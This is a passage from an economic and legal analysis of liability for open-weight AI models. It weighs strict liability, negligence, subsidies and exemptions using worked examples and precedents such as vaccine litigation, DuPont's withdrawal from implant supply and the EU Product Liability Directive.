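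The cases don't always support Hylton's reading. In *Rickards v. Lothian* (1913), an intruder maliciously made an upper-floor washroom overflow, and the water ruined a dealer's books two floors below. The court refused to hold the building's manager strictly liable. Hylton attributes this to the social benefits of supplying water, while Shavell, in the 2018 article on uncommon activities, attributes it to the low risk of an ordinary bathroom. Both readings fit the result, but for a model that is both highly useful and highly dangerous, Hylton's would weigh against strict liability and Shavell's in favor of it.

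If demand for an activity falls steadily as its price rises, strict liability is better than negligence only when the activity's harm to outsiders is more than twice its benefit to them. In an example from Shavell, a blasting firm causes $5,000 of harm on each job and brings outsiders $1,000 of benefits, so ideally it would pay $4,000. It pays $1,000 too much under strict liability, which charges it for the full harm, and $4,000 too little under negligence, which charges a careful firm nothing. Strict liability is better here because its error is smaller. Negligence would become the better rule if the outside benefits passed $2,500, even though the blasting could still do noticeably more harm than good to outsiders.

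Ramakrishnan applies Hylton's argument to foundation models, the models on which developers build chatbots and agents. Ramakrishnan argues that they are as general-purpose as computers or the internet, and that such technologies are especially likely to benefit people who don't pay for them. If a model taught programming so well that a novice learned enough to break into someone's cryptocurrency wallet, a fully general rule of strict liability would make the developer pay for the theft, even though the same lessons help many honest students. Ramakrishnan thinks virtually every court would reject that result.

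However, generality increases the harms as well as the benefits, because a model that can do almost anything is also useful to more criminals. Knowing that a model is general-purpose therefore isn't enough to determine which are larger. Ramakrishnan gives good reasons to expect large external benefits but doesn't estimate them, and Hylton's theory depends on how the benefits compare with the harms.

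Hylton (2006), in *Liability Externalities and the Law*, argues that a benefit is external only if the market fails to take it into account. He was replying to Robert Cooter and Ariel Porat, who had proposed lowering the damages that some doctors pay, arguing that doctors do their patients more good than they are paid for. Hylton answered that patients know treatment is worth more to them than the fee, and their demand reflects that. If this benefit counted as external, so would the benefit people get from food. By the same reasoning, much of what paying subscribers get from a closed model is not external. People who download free weights pay the developer nothing, so the argument from external benefits is stronger for open weights than for AI in general.

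Hylton's third rule, no duty of care, would be hard to defend here even if the gains from open weights were enormous, because in the worked example it would lead to the same careless release as no liability.

### Strict liability with a subsidy

Shavell and Weil agree that external benefits matter but would keep strict liability. They think the government should charge the developer for the harm and reward it separately for the good. Shavell would pay the blasting firm a subsidy of $1,000 a job and make it liable for the full $5,000, so that it bears the correct net cost of $4,000. Weil suggests grants, tax credits and prizes for AI development that benefits others.

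In the worked example, a subsidy equal to the gains to others changes the developer's payoffs as follows.

| Choice | Strict liability alone | With subsidy, if others gain 100 from open release | With subsidy, if others gain 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed access | 35 | 45 | 45 |
| Open weights, careless | −20 | 80 | 0 |
| Open weights, careful | 0 | 100 | 20 |

The developer's payoffs now equal the social totals, so the developer publishes with care when others gain 100 and keeps the model closed when they gain 20. Under negligence, it wrongly published in the second case too, unless the court was willing to judge whether the release itself was negligent.

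Cooter and Porat proposed instead to reduce the damages owed by someone who benefits others without being paid for it. This works badly for open weights. Careful release causes harm of 50 and gives others 100, so the correct payment is minus 50, but a court cannot award less than zero. A developer who released carelessly, causing harm of 80, would also owe nothing, so it would have no reason to pay for testing. Hylton warned that lower damages might weaken the incentive to take care in this way. A separate subsidy avoids the problem because the developer still saves 30 in damages by testing.

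An agency setting the subsidy does not need an exact estimate, because careful open release becomes the developer's best choice once its subsidy exceeds the one for closed access by more than 35. If others actually gain 100, the agency could estimate 50 and still get the right decision. Mistakes are more likely when the true gain is near 45, but they do little harm there because the two options are almost equally good.

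The larger difficulty is that applicants would know more than the agency and would be paid more for claiming larger benefits, so a company deciding whether to publish would have a reason to commission an optimistic study. Ramakrishnan doubts that a government could run such a scheme even for cars, whose uses are well known, and thinks it even less feasible for models, whose uses nobody can list in advance. Under a negligence rule, a court judging the release would also have to weigh its benefits, but only after someone had been hurt and had sued, when the model's uses would be better known. The disadvantage of negligence is that most of the people who benefit from the model would not be in court with the victim.

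Weil notes that Congress has already allocated billions of dollars to AI subsidies, and concludes that excusing developers from liability for the risks they create is probably an unnecessary and poorly targeted extra subsidy. That would be a good answer if the existing money rewarded developers for publishing weights. General research funding does nothing to close the shortfall of 35, because a company receives it whether or not it publishes.

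Weil allows leniency as an exception if making developers bear their risks would reduce the benefits to others by more than it reduces the harm, and if no more precise way to reward those benefits exists. The worked example meets the first condition when outside gains are large, because moving from careful open release to closed access reduces other people's benefits by 90 and the harm to them by only 45. When the outside gains from open release are 20, the move reduces their benefits by only 10, so leniency is a mistake. The second condition depends on legislatures, because a court can impose strict liability by itself but cannot create the subsidy meant to accompany it. Ramakrishnan reasonably concludes that courts should not impose strict liability until that subsidy exists.

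### Would a subsidy protect useful capabilities?

Ramakrishnan's sharpest objection is that a general subsidy for release leaves a developer's other decisions distorted, including what the model can do and what it refuses to do. If a developer must pay whenever someone uses the model's answer about safe doses of a common medicine to harm themselves, the developer has a reason to make the model refuse such questions far too often. A generous grant for releasing the model doesn't change that, because the developer receives it however often the model refuses.

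Suppose a developer is deciding whether to remove a model's ability to find flaws in software. Keeping the ability would add 5 to the developer's earnings, provide benefits worth 30 to people who defend computer systems, and cause expected harm of 20. Society would gain 15 on net, but under strict liability the developer would lose 15. A flat subsidy of 100 per release would not change the developer's decision to remove the ability, because it would receive the 100 either way. The developer would keep the ability only if doing so raised the subsidy by more than 15. Under negligence, a court applying the Hand formula would compare the 35 of benefits lost by removing the ability with the 20 of harm prevented, and would find that keeping it was reasonable.

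Shavell's proposal still works in principle, because the subsidy equals the external benefit and so would rise by 30 for the more capable model. But an agency would have to estimate the external benefit of each important capability and revise the estimate whenever a rival published something similar. Ramakrishnan calls legislation of that kind unlikely, and concedes that a negligence rule also discourages some useful capabilities, because careful developers still face legal costs and mistaken verdicts.

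The distortion would probably be cruder for open weights than for the chatbots in most of Ramakrishnan's examples. Since users can remove an open model's refusals, its developer would have to keep knowledge that could be misused out of the training data, and honest users would lose it too.

Legislators might avoid some of this by keeping negligence for most harms and imposing strict liability only for those caused by abnormally dangerous capabilities. Ramakrishnan contrasts the ability to send emails very efficiently, which is broadly useful, with the ability to design new pathogens. The narrower rule fits Hylton's theory well, because relatively few people outside a laboratory benefit from being able to design pathogens and the possible harm is immense. But judges would be unlikely to adopt it without legislation, since they have generally applied strict liability to people who use very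 dangerous things and not to those who sell them.

### How large are the benefits of open models?

The best-known estimate of the value of open source covers ordinary software. *The Value of Open Source Software* (Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou, 2024) calculates that writing the most widely used open-source programs once more from scratch would cost about $4.15 billion. It puts their value to users at $8.8 trillion, which is what firms would spend if each had to recreate the programs it uses. The gap shows that the writers of a free program may collect very little of its value. But the larger figure is surely too high as a measure of what society would lose, because if free programs vanished, some company would write replacements and sell them to everyone.

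*The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) uses data from OpenRouter, a service through which customers send requests to many different AI models and which handled just under 1% of the market. Closed models processed about 80% of its text, although they cost about six times as much on average and leading open models typically matched their performance within months. Nagle and Yue looked for cases in which a customer had chosen a closed model when an open one was both cheaper and better on standard tests. Switching to the open model in all of those cases would have saved customers between $104 million and $146 million in 2025. Scaling up to the whole market, they estimated a saving of $24.8 billion a year, with a range from $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion.

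The $24.8 billion is a benefit that customers could have had but did not take. To estimate the benefit they did receive, Nagle and Yue ran the calculation in reverse, moving users of open models to closed ones, and got only $350 million to $1.23 billion a year. The $24.8 billion estimate also assumes that customers had no good reason to prefer closed models, though some may have valued reliability or distrusted foreign developers. Much of that sum would be a transfer from closed developers to customers. Society gains only to the extent that open models are cheaper to run or attract people whom the higher prices had kept away.

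Other factors would raise the estimate. Nagle and Yue left out models that people run on their own machines, models that users have adapted, and the knowledge other researchers gain from open releases. They think these benefits may be larger than the ones they measured. Usage has also shifted since their study. Tunguz's *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* reports that open-weight models handled 69.1% of the classified traffic on OpenRouter in a later snapshot, though developers there can switch models more easily than most customers.

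None of these studies measures how much value one more release adds, which is what a court or anyone setting a subsidy would need to know. A strong open model may be worth billions to its users if no other exists, but very little if it is published a month after three similar ones, even though the total value of open models is then higher. The gains from closed access, which are not trivial, also have to be subtracted. Nagle and Yue cite a survey-based estimate that chatbots such as ChatGPT give their users $97 billion in value beyond what they pay.

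The people who measure these benefits often have a stake in the result. *Open Source AI is Transforming the Economy* (Nagle, 2025), written for the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects, introduces a review of the evidence. Meta, which has published many open models, commissioned that review. Its findings may still be right, but a subsidy office would have to rely on a good deal of research like it.

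The developer's own gains from openness are also uncertain. Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, combined data from Hugging Face with developers' documentation to model how companies choose their degree of openness. In their preliminary estimates, the immediate benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs. They explain the gap by developers' expectation that they will learn from the people who build on a model and use the lessons to improve the next one. They infer the size of this later gain by assuming that companies choose openness sensibly and calculating how large the future benefits must be to justify that choice. If they are right, developers eventually recover some of the value that seems to go to others, so the external benefit is smaller than it looks. But if a company already loses money on openness in the short run, a small expected liability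 may be enough to make it decide against openness.

### Childhood vaccines in the 1980s

American vaccine makers once faced a similar imbalance. A vaccinated child protects other children by not infecting them, but the maker cannot charge the other children's parents for that protection. Ramakrishnan cites vaccines as a highly beneficial product that liability has probably driven from the market or kept in short supply.

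Parents alleged that the pertussis component of DTP, a combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis (whooping cough), had caused brain damage in their children, and a television documentary brought the allegation to a wide audience in 1982. According to the US Supreme Court in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), plaintiffs filed nine suits against DTP makers between 1978 and 1981, but more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Two of the three domestic makers withdrew. The third, Lederle, estimated that its potential liability was 200 times its annual sales. The price of a dose rose from well under a dollar at the start of the decade to $11.40 in 1986, of which Lederle set aside about $8 for liability.

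Congress responded that year with a law that sends most claims to a compensation fund. Ramakrishnan quotes the law professor Nora Freeman Engstrom, who wrote that shielding vaccine makers had revitalised the market and partly stabilised prices.

Liability very probably caused most of the price rise. The $8 figure came from Lederle, which had an interest in blaming lawyers, but the economist Richard Manning (1994), in *Changing Rules in Tort Law and the Market for Childhood Vaccines*, also attributed most of the increase to litigation. The evidence that liability drove companies out of the market is weaker. Companies had been leaving the American vaccine business since before the wave of suits, partly because vaccines earned less than other drugs, and one of the two that stopped selling DTP returned before Congress acted. The 1984 shortage began with production problems at Lederle, though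 it would have mattered less if the other makers had still been selling.

It is also doubtful that the makers caused the harm they were paying for. Later research found little evidence that DTP causes lasting brain damage. If it does not, the makers would have owed nothing for those injuries under a strict liability rule applied without error, and the price rose because suits were costly to defend and the makers feared mistaken verdicts. A negligence rule offers only partial protection against these problems, because a jury that is wrong about what caused an injury can also be wrong about whether the maker was careful. The episode is therefore stronger evidence that expected lawsuits can disrupt the supply of a very beneficial product than that a negligence rule would have kept the supply secure.

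Most American children still got the vaccine, because schools required it and parents, insurers and governments paid the higher price. That price covered Lederle's expected legal costs and kept it in the market. A developer that gives its weights away cannot recover its expected legal costs by charging more for them.

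## Can a model given away free carry the cost of liability?

A company that sells a risky product can recover the damages it expects to pay by charging more, as Lederle did with its vaccine. Economists call this pass-through. It keeps the seller in business and makes buyers pay for the harm their use is likely to cause, so they stop using the product where it isn't worth the higher price. A developer that gives its weights away has no price to raise, so it gets neither effect.

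### How a price carries expected harm

Suppose each use of a product costs c to supply and causes expected harm of h. Under strict liability, a seller facing competition charges c + h. A customer who values the use at v buys only if

v > c + h

which is also the condition for the use to be worth having for society. Under negligence, a careful seller adds only the cost of its care, and customers ignore the harm that remains.

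Well-informed customers might consider the risk of harm even if the price doesn't include it. Beard, Ford and colleagues (2009), in *Tort Liability for Software Developers*, point out that people who buy their own software can weigh its full price, including the cost of the accidents they expect to suffer. Logue, in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, is more doubtful, because people misjudge such risks and their health insurers don't charge them more for using a dangerous AI product. He would therefore include the cost of insurance in the product's price. When the victim is a stranger, even a perfectly informed customer has no financial reason to consider the harm unless the price includes it.

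Suppose people want to run 100 million tasks a year on an AI model. Computing costs $1 a task, and each task causes 50 cents of expected harm to strangers. Users value 80 million of the tasks at $3 each and the other 20 million at $1.25 each. The table leaves out anything the developer gains from publishing.

| Arrangement | User's cost per task | Tasks run (millions) | Expected harm ($ millions) | Net gain to society ($ millions) |
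|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid calls, no liability | $1.00 | 100 | 50 | 115 |
| Paid calls, strict liability | $1.50 | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| Free weights, published | $1.00 | 100 | 50 | 115 |
| Free weights, withheld | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When customers pay for each call, strict liability ends the 20 million tasks that cost society more than they are worth. The provider collects an extra $40 million from customers and expects to pay the same amount in damages.

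With free weights, users pay only for their own computing, so all 100 million tasks go ahead and the developer expects to owe $50 million. If N is the number of tasks that people will run and G is what the developer gains by publishing, it publishes only if

G > h × N

Liability then works as a single lump-sum cost of releasing the model. The developer can reduce h beforehand by testing and filtering, but after publication it has no way to discourage the least valuable uses. If G is $60 million, it publishes, and people use the model exactly as they would have without liability. If G is $30 million, it withholds the model, and society loses a net gain of $115 million to eliminate tasks that were costing it $5 million. Popularity makes the problem worse, because wider use of a free model exposes its developer to more claims without the added revenue a paid service would earn.

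The example favors pricing, though, because it spreads the harm evenly over all the tasks. Suppose instead that all $50 million of harm comes from a few criminals who would pay thousands of dollars a task, so a higher price wouldn't stop them. The provider would have to spread the same damages over the 80 million more valuable tasks, at 62.5 cents each. That price would exclude the other 20 million tasks, which are harmless and worth $5 million more than their computing cost.

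A paid service can protect itself against deliberate misuse more through its contract with customers than through its price. It can check who customers are, limit what they do, close their accounts or make business customers promise to cover its losses. A developer of open weights can write conditions into the licence, but *Untangling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) observes that release severely weakens its ability to enforce them. The developer also cannot count the copies. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio that run compressed models on ordinary computers, where no cloud company can see them. Nearly all software licences also disclaim liability, as *Tainted Source Code* (Choi, 2025) notes, but a disclaimer is an agreement with the user, not with third parties such as a hospital the user attacks.

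### Income from elsewhere

Most companies that give away expensive models expect to benefit from doing so. Nobel and colleagues call Meta's release of its Llama models a self-interested business decision, meant partly to crowd out competitors' proprietary systems. They add that start-ups often need to rent computers to run an open model at scale, which brings business to the big cloud companies. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer*, a copyright case that Choi cites, an American appeals court similarly observed that the creators of free software can gain substantial economic benefits even though no money changes hands.

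This income can pay for liability if it is large enough and depends on the release. A cloud business that would earn the same from hosting other companies' models gives its owner no reason to accept the extra risk. Even when the income does depend on the release, the developer will struggle to pass the cost of liability on to its customers. Suppose its cloud service handles 40 million of the 100 million tasks. To recover $50 million from those customers, it would have to add $1.25 to the price of a $1 task. A rival cloud company can host the same weights without the surcharge, so the customers would leave. The developer would then have to pay out of its existing profits, making liability a lump cost again.

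If every hosting company were liable for harm done through its own service, each would add about 50 cents to its price, and none could undercut the others by ignoring the harm. People who run the model on their own machines would still pay nothing extra.

Other kinds of indirect income fit the risk differently. A chip maker that publishes a model may sell more chips as more people run it, including people it never hears from, so its income at least grows with use. But it can't charge more for a chip that will run its own model than for one that will run somebody else's. A reputation that attracts good engineers comes mostly from the release itself and doesn't grow with the millionth download. (It may also suffer badly if the model becomes known for a disaster.)

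Weakening a rival can be worth a great deal to a large company, perhaps enough to cover substantial damages. Much of that gain is the rival's loss, so it does little to justify a release from society's point of view. Liability could therefore stop a university from releasing its model while companies with a strategic motive still release theirs, even if the university's model is just as useful and no more dangerous. Jamison and Yu's preliminary finding that openness recovers less than half of its immediate cost in the short run suggests that many releasers have little money to spare for damages.

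### Why chemical companies stopped supplying implant makers

The closest natural experiment comes from a market where suppliers charged a price but earned almost nothing from the risky use. In the 1980s the American company Vitek made jaw implants that each contained about five cents' worth of material from the chemical company DuPont, whose total revenue from the implants was a few thousand dollars. The implants began to break up inside patients, and Vitek went bankrupt in June 1990. Patients then sued DuPont. *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) reports that DuPont faced 651 lawsuits involving 1,605 patients and spouses. It won every case that went to trial, but this took ten years and cost more than $40 million.

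At five cents each, that revenue implies tens of thousands of implants, so the lawsuits cost DuPont several hundred dollars or more per implant. Patients might well have paid that much extra for a working jaw. But nobody had foreseen the cost, and afterwards suppliers and device makers would have had to agree on the size of the remaining risk and write it into many small contracts. DuPont stopped selling material for permanent implants, and other large suppliers did the same. In an industry survey, about 60% of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits. Many of those that kept selling required the buyer to promise to cover the supplier's losses and to prove it had the insurance or assets to do so.

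Galasso and Luo measured the effect on innovation by counting patents. They sorted 46,645 American medical device patents, applied for between 1985 and 1995, into 2,696 narrow technical categories. They counted a category as implants if at least 80% of its patents were for implants. They then compared the change in implant patenting after 1990 with the change in patenting for other medical devices, a method called difference-in-differences, which removes any influence that affected both groups equally. They left out jaw and breast implants, where patients had good reason to be wary of the products themselves.

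After 1990, implant categories had about 0.56 fewer patents a year than the comparison predicted, a fall of 36%. Patenting in the two groups had followed similar trends before 1990, and the gap widened as more suppliers withdrew. American firms' implant patenting also fell relative to that of foreign firms, which could buy from foreign suppliers more easily. This makes falling demand for implants a less likely explanation. Patenting by the chemical companies didn't fall noticeably, even at DuPont, because implants were a small part of their business.

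Galasso and Luo explain the withdrawal with a model in which a supplier with no production costs faces demand of 1 − p at price p. Without liability, it charges 1/2. If each unit brings expected liability of l, its best price is (1 + l)/2, so it passes on half of the liability and sells less. Once l exceeds 1, no buyer will pay enough to cover the expected liability, and the supplier leaves. A developer that gives its weights away charges nothing, so in this model it loses money at any positive l unless it has other income.

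DuPont could also refuse to supply implant makers and go on selling to everyone else. A developer that publishes model weights cannot exclude the people likely to misuse them, so one very risky use may lead it to withhold the weights from everyone. However, implant sales were trivial to DuPont, while a developer may have built its strategy around openness and may put up with a good deal of litigation before giving it up.

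The study doesn't establish that product liability generally discourages innovation. Galasso and Luo cite two earlier studies, one of them their own, in which more liability was associated with more research or patenting on average. Their *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* examines lawsuits over medical devices and finds no slowdown in firms' patenting, and signs that litigation led firms to develop safer devices. Unlike the suppliers of five-cent materials, device makers earn most of their income from the products they are sued over, so they have both the money to cover the risk and a reason to reduce it.

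In 1998, Congress exempted suppliers of implant materials from liability as long as they took no part in designing or making the implants. Patenting began to recover gradually four or five years later. Galasso and Luo offer this only as an illustration, since other things changed too, but supporters of an exemption for open models would want this kind of evidence.

### Should people who give models away be exempt?

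In *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, Choi (2026) argues that such an exemption would revive charitable immunity, a doctrine that American courts rightly abandoned. It protected hospitals, churches and other charities from being sued for carelessness. Massachusetts adopted it in 1876, and about forty states eventually followed. Most of them gave it up from the 1940s onwards. Judges saw no reason why a charity's good works should excuse harm to a particular victim, and liability insurance had become affordable. Choi argues that the public benefits of an open model likewise don't excuse a failure to take care.

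Legislatures later gave some donors partial protection. California passed a law protecting food donors in 1977, every state had one within about ten years, and a federal law followed in 1996. It protects people who donate apparently wholesome food in good faith, unless they are grossly negligent or cause harm intentionally. Most states also rule out strict liability for contaminated blood but still allow negligence claims. Choi would follow this pattern for donated code, holding donors liable only for something worse than ordinary carelessness, with an exception for purely academic publication. He says the same principle extends to open weights.

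The case for protecting donors rests partly on fairness, since a volunteer could have avoided all risk by contributing nothing, and partly on maintaining the supply of donations. Wu (2026) proposes in *Fault-Based Liability for Artificial Intelligence Torts* to exempt non-commercial, fully open-source AI systems to encourage their development, while accepting that openness may increase misuse. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* warns that reforms such as state bills to expand developers' liability for misuse or modification would discourage open frontier models.

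The history of food donation partly supports this worry. Walmart refused to donate food for fear of being sued, which helped persuade Congress to limit donors' liability, although a later review found no documented lawsuit against a food donor before or after the law. Like DuPont, a shop giving away old bread gains so little that even a remote risk of a lawsuit can stop it.

Choi's position requires fault, so it threatens open release less than it may seem to. A developer that took reasonable care would owe nothing for any remaining harm, so the lump cost would be mainly the cost of that care and of defending lawsuits. The comparison with charities is also strongest for the largest developers. A charity hospital or a company with a profitable cloud business can budget for an insurance premium, but a graduate student who uploads an adapted model has no such budget. Atkinson (2025), in *Open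 Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, draws roughly this line, holding open models to the same standards as closed ones except for a narrow safe harbour for genuine non-commercial research.

### The European line between commercial and free supply

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, draws its line at commercial activity and exempts only open-source software supplied outside it. The new rules cover products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. (The original text said after 9 December, and a correction in May 2026 moved the date by a day.)

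Software supplied free of charge can still be commercial. The directive's definition of market supply includes free products if the supplier provides them in the course of a commercial activity. According to the preamble, uploading software to an open repository doesn't by itself count as market supply, and supply by non-profit organisations usually won't count either. Supplying software in exchange for a price or personal data does count, unless the supplier uses the data only to improve the software's security or compatibility.

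Publishing weights to win cloud customers would probably count as commercial activity, but it is less clear whether publishing them only to recruit engineers or weaken a rival would. The preamble also describes open-source software as software that anyone may freely use, modify and redistribute, so weights under a licence that forbids certain uses may not qualify as open source.

A developer whose release counts as commercial can't use its licence to escape liability to an injured person. But its liability may still be modest when criminals misuse the model. Only natural persons can claim, so a hacked hospital could not, though a patient injured as a result might. The claimant must also show that the model was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect. Courts must consider foreseeable misuse, but a deliberate attack is much harder to fit into that category than the preamble's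 examples of inattentive workers and children.

The line makes some economic sense, because the developers it makes liable are more likely to have income to cover the cost. But it depends on how a developer earns money, not on how dangerous the model is, so two equally risky models can be treated differently. Liability also starts abruptly, so a developer can face damages larger than the income that made it liable. Suppose a non-profit laboratory earns $2 million a year by selling access to its own open model, and this makes it a commercial supplier with $5 million of expected damages. It would do better to stop charging, even if the $2 million had been paying for its safety testing.

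The exemption does not cover companies that build free software into their own products. If a manufacturer puts an exempt model into a medical app and a defect in the model injures a patient, the patient can claim against the manufacturer but not against whoever published the weights. This moves liability to a company that has customers and a contract and usually charges a price, so it can pass the cost of liability on to buyers. The shift does not address criminals who download the same weights and sell no product.

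## What does a vague standard of reasonable care do to release and testing?

The negligence figures so far are for a developer that knows how much care a court will demand. In practice, a developer has to guess, because it chooses its tests and filters before release and a judge or jury decides, perhaps years later, whether they were reasonable. This uncertainty can make the developer spend more or less on care. It can also lead the developer to keep the weights private, or to avoid examining closely what its model can do.

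### How uncertainty changes the amount of care

The standard analysis comes from Craswell and Calfee (1986), in *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards*. Their earlier working paper, *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (1985), sets out the mathematics. With a clear standard, the chance of losing in court drops to zero once care reaches the efficient level, x*. With a vague one, it falls gradually as care rises. Call that chance P(x), and let l(x) be the expected harm at care level x, as before. The developer then minimizes

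x + P(x) × l(x)

At x*, one more dollar of care prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm. The developer saves only part of that dollar, because it might have escaped paying anyway, and this tempts it to spend too little. But the extra dollar also makes it less likely to lose, and a developer that loses pays for all the harm, including harm that no reasonable precaution would have stopped. This tempts it to spend too much. It spends too much if

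(fall in P from one more dollar of care) × l(x*) > 1 − P(x*)

The table adds detail to the earlier worked example, in which spending 10 on care cut the expected harm of open release from 80 to 50. All amounts are invented and in millions of dollars, and the best level of care for society is still 10. Fairly predictable courts set standards close to 10, with nine out of ten standards falling between 5 and 15. Erratic courts set standards that are barely more predictable than a coin toss.

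| Care | Expected harm | Chance of losing, predictable courts | Care plus expected damages | Chance of losing, erratic courts | Care plus expected damages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 100% | 80.0 | 54% | 43.2 |
| 5 | 57 | 95% | 59.2 | 52% | 34.6 |
| 10 | 50 | 50% | 35.0 | 50% | 35.0 |
| 15 | 47 | 5% | 17.4 | 48% | 37.6 |
| 20 | 45 | 0% | 20.0 | 46% | 40.7 |

If the developer publishes and courts are fairly predictable, it spends 15 on care, which is 5 more than the ideal amount, because the extra spending nearly eliminates the risk of losing in court. When courts are erratic, it spends only 5 because extra care hardly improves its chances.

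If courts' errors follow a bell curve centred on the right standard, the developer spends too much on care when their standard deviation (roughly, the typical error) is below about 0.8 × l(x*), where l(x*) is the harm that remains after proper care, and too little when it is above that. The threshold here is 40, or four times the right amount of care. The standard deviation is about 3 for the predictable courts and 100 for the erratic ones. Schwartz (1998), in *Legal Error*, similarly concludes that developers usually take excessive care unless courts' views vary a great deal. Calfee and Craswell find that too little care is most likely when proper care would leave almost no harm. Since even a carefully tested open model may still cause a lot of harm, a vague standard seems more likely to make its developer too cautious than too careless.

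Schwartz credits the legal scholars Kahan and Grady with the objection that courts never cause excessive care by mistakenly setting the standard too high. Suppose a cricket club should build a ten-foot fence, but courts demand eleven feet. If the club builds ten feet and a ball sails over at twenty, an eleven-foot fence wouldn't have stopped it, so the club shouldn't have to pay for that injury. It would owe damages only for balls that passed between ten and eleven feet, and since ten feet is the efficient height, paying for those is cheaper than building the extra foot. Schwartz finds the argument persuasive in principle but suspects that courts award full damages when they can't tell which injuries proper care would have prevented. If someone used a model with slightly too little filtering to carry out a cyberattack, courts often couldn't tell whether proper filtering would have prevented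 it.

### Withholding the model instead of adding care

The developer in the example can also choose closed access, which earns it 40. Open release earns 60 before the costs of care and damages. Under a clear standard, the developer keeps 50 after those costs, so it releases the weights. With the fairly predictable courts, whose typical error is 3, it keeps 42.6, which still makes release slightly better than closed access. If the typical error rose to 5, the most it could keep from release would be slightly under 40, so it would choose closed access.

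The developer would also keep the weights closed if courts were erratic, because publishing would leave it with only 25.4. So the careless release that the model predicts under erratic courts doesn't happen here. Such release is a danger mainly with developers that have no profitable closed service.

Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, explain why uncertainty can matter more for the decision to publish than for the level of care. A firm already spending the most profitable amount on care gains little from a small adjustment, but a greater chance of punishment directly reduces its profit. They think this is why large companies will accept less favorable rules if the rules are clear. According to their summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2017), uncertainty harms firms when worse conduct is more likely to attract enforcement, a condition that probably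 holds in most lawsuits.

Kahan's argument is less reassuring here because the cricket club bears the whole cost of an unnecessary foot of fence, while a developer that stays closed loses only 10 and other people lose 90. Suppose a court might wrongly find a careful release negligent and award only the 45 of harm that closed access would have avoided. The developer would publish only if it thought the chance of that mistake was below 10/45, or about 22%.

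A vague standard can therefore work much like strict liability, as a charge on publishing that blocks good releases as well as bad ones. It is poor at preventing the bad ones because the size of the charge depends on how confused the courts are, not on how much harm the model does.

Calfee and Craswell suggest that courts could offset excessive care by aiming for a lower standard or awarding smaller damages. Shavell's argument about activity levels supports a higher standard instead. To choose between these corrections, a court would need to know how large its own errors are, but Schwartz found no evidence on how often courts make such errors or how injurers respond to them.

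### Why the error may be wider for open weights

Courts give weight to an industry's customs, and AI Frontiers objects that the customs of AI development come mainly from closed developers, which can monitor their users. One judge might find it careless to publish weights without such monitoring. Another might find that a developer can't be careless for failing to do monitoring that was impossible, and a third that the developer shouldn't have given up control. These views imply very different amounts of care, and developers can't yet look to a body of precedent to predict which one a court will take.

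Slater's principle that each party's duties should depend on what it knows and controls would remove part of this uncertainty. A court that adopted it would not blame a publisher for failing to monitor users it cannot see. The court would still have to decide how much filtering and testing was enough before release, and there would still be disagreement over whether publishing can itself be careless.

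Courts clarify a vague standard by deciding disputes. If developers withhold their models because the standard is unclear, fewer disputes about carefully tested open releases will arise, and precedent may develop slowly. The early cases may also be unrepresentative, because the developers still willing to release their models could be the ones with the least to lose.

Legislators have tried to make the law more predictable by exempting models that took little computing power to train. AI Frontiers objects that such thresholds create a "regulatory cliff". A developer has few duties below the threshold but may face liability of uncertain size just above it for what strangers do with the model, even though a model trained with 1% more computing power is hardly more dangerous. In the worked example, open release is worth only 10 more to the developer than closed access, so if crossing the threshold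 raised expected legal costs by more than 10, the developer would train a smaller model or keep the larger one closed.

The problem is that developers who cross a clear computing-power threshold suddenly face a vague duty. Such a threshold can still make sense if risk rises sharply around it or if small developers could not afford to comply. But computing power is a crude measure of danger, and a fixed threshold covers more developers as training gets cheaper.

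The AI Frontiers essay probably overstates how much liability the existing thresholds trigger. California's frontier law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵, and open models above that threshold lose an exemption from some documentation duties. Both laws mainly impose regulatory duties, not liability for damages. The essay's examples of caution also do not isolate the effect of law. In 2025 OpenAI published an open model two days before releasing the more capable, closed GPT-5, and Meta delayed its largest open model. Both companies cited uncertainty about risk, but they also had commercial reasons to keep their best models private.

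Ramakrishnan answers worries about mistaken verdicts and legal costs by pointing out that judges can end weak claims before trial. They can rule that the defendant owed no duty, or that no reasonable jury could find carelessness. Courts have held, for example, that car dealers need not check whether their customers have driving licences. Similar rulings could protect developers from claims over generally useful abilities while letting claims over grave dangers go ahead. Judges would have less room to do this under strict liability.

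This is a good reason to expect the law to become more predictable, but it only helps the first developer to publish a little. That developer has to pay lawyers before it learns how the judge will rule, and even DuPont's victories in the jaw implant cases were expensive. A ruling in one state also doesn't bind courts in another. Judges could also be too lenient. If they dismissed claims against careful and careless developers alike, taking extra care would no longer give a developer any more protection in court.

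### Evidence from medical malpractice

Medicine offers some of the best evidence on how people respond to a change in the standard of care. American courts once judged doctors by the customs of the area where they practiced. Over several decades, most states switched to a national standard based on customs across the country, which changed what the law required of doctors wherever local and national practice differed.

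*The Impact of Medical Liability Standards on Regional Variations in Physician Behavior* (Frakes, 2013) compared how often doctors used various treatments and diagnostic procedures before and after the switch. The gap between a state's rates and the national rates shrank by 30% to 50%.

Frakes and Jena (2014), in *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?*, studied whether patients received better care when states adopted national standards, as about 14 did during the study period. They used hospital records from 1979 to 2005 and health surveys from 1987 to 2008 to measure deaths from conditions such as heart attacks and strokes, avoidable hospital admissions, injuries to mothers in childbirth, and cancer screening. When the new standard required better care than doctors had been giving, quality rose substantially towards it, but quality did not fall when the standard required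 less.

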